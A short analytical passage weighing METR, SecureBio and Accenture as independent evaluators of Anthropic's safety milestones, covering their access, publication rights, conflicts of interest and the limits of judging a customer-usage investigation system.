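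METR is now a plausible candidate for the outside judge of Anthropic's milestones. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access and would publish their risk assessments. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

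Other evaluators would be less suitable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish at its current level of access. Accenture has more at stake commercially. Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can also avoid strict ones, so a government register like the one in Anthropic's draft law might help.

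Even METR couldn't currently judge the investigation system fully, because the system examines how customers use Claude and METR can't access customer data. Anthropic would have to build test cases without real customer information or let METR see anonymised ones. Collecting twenty results would also take nearly two years at the roadmap's pace of seven in about eight months.
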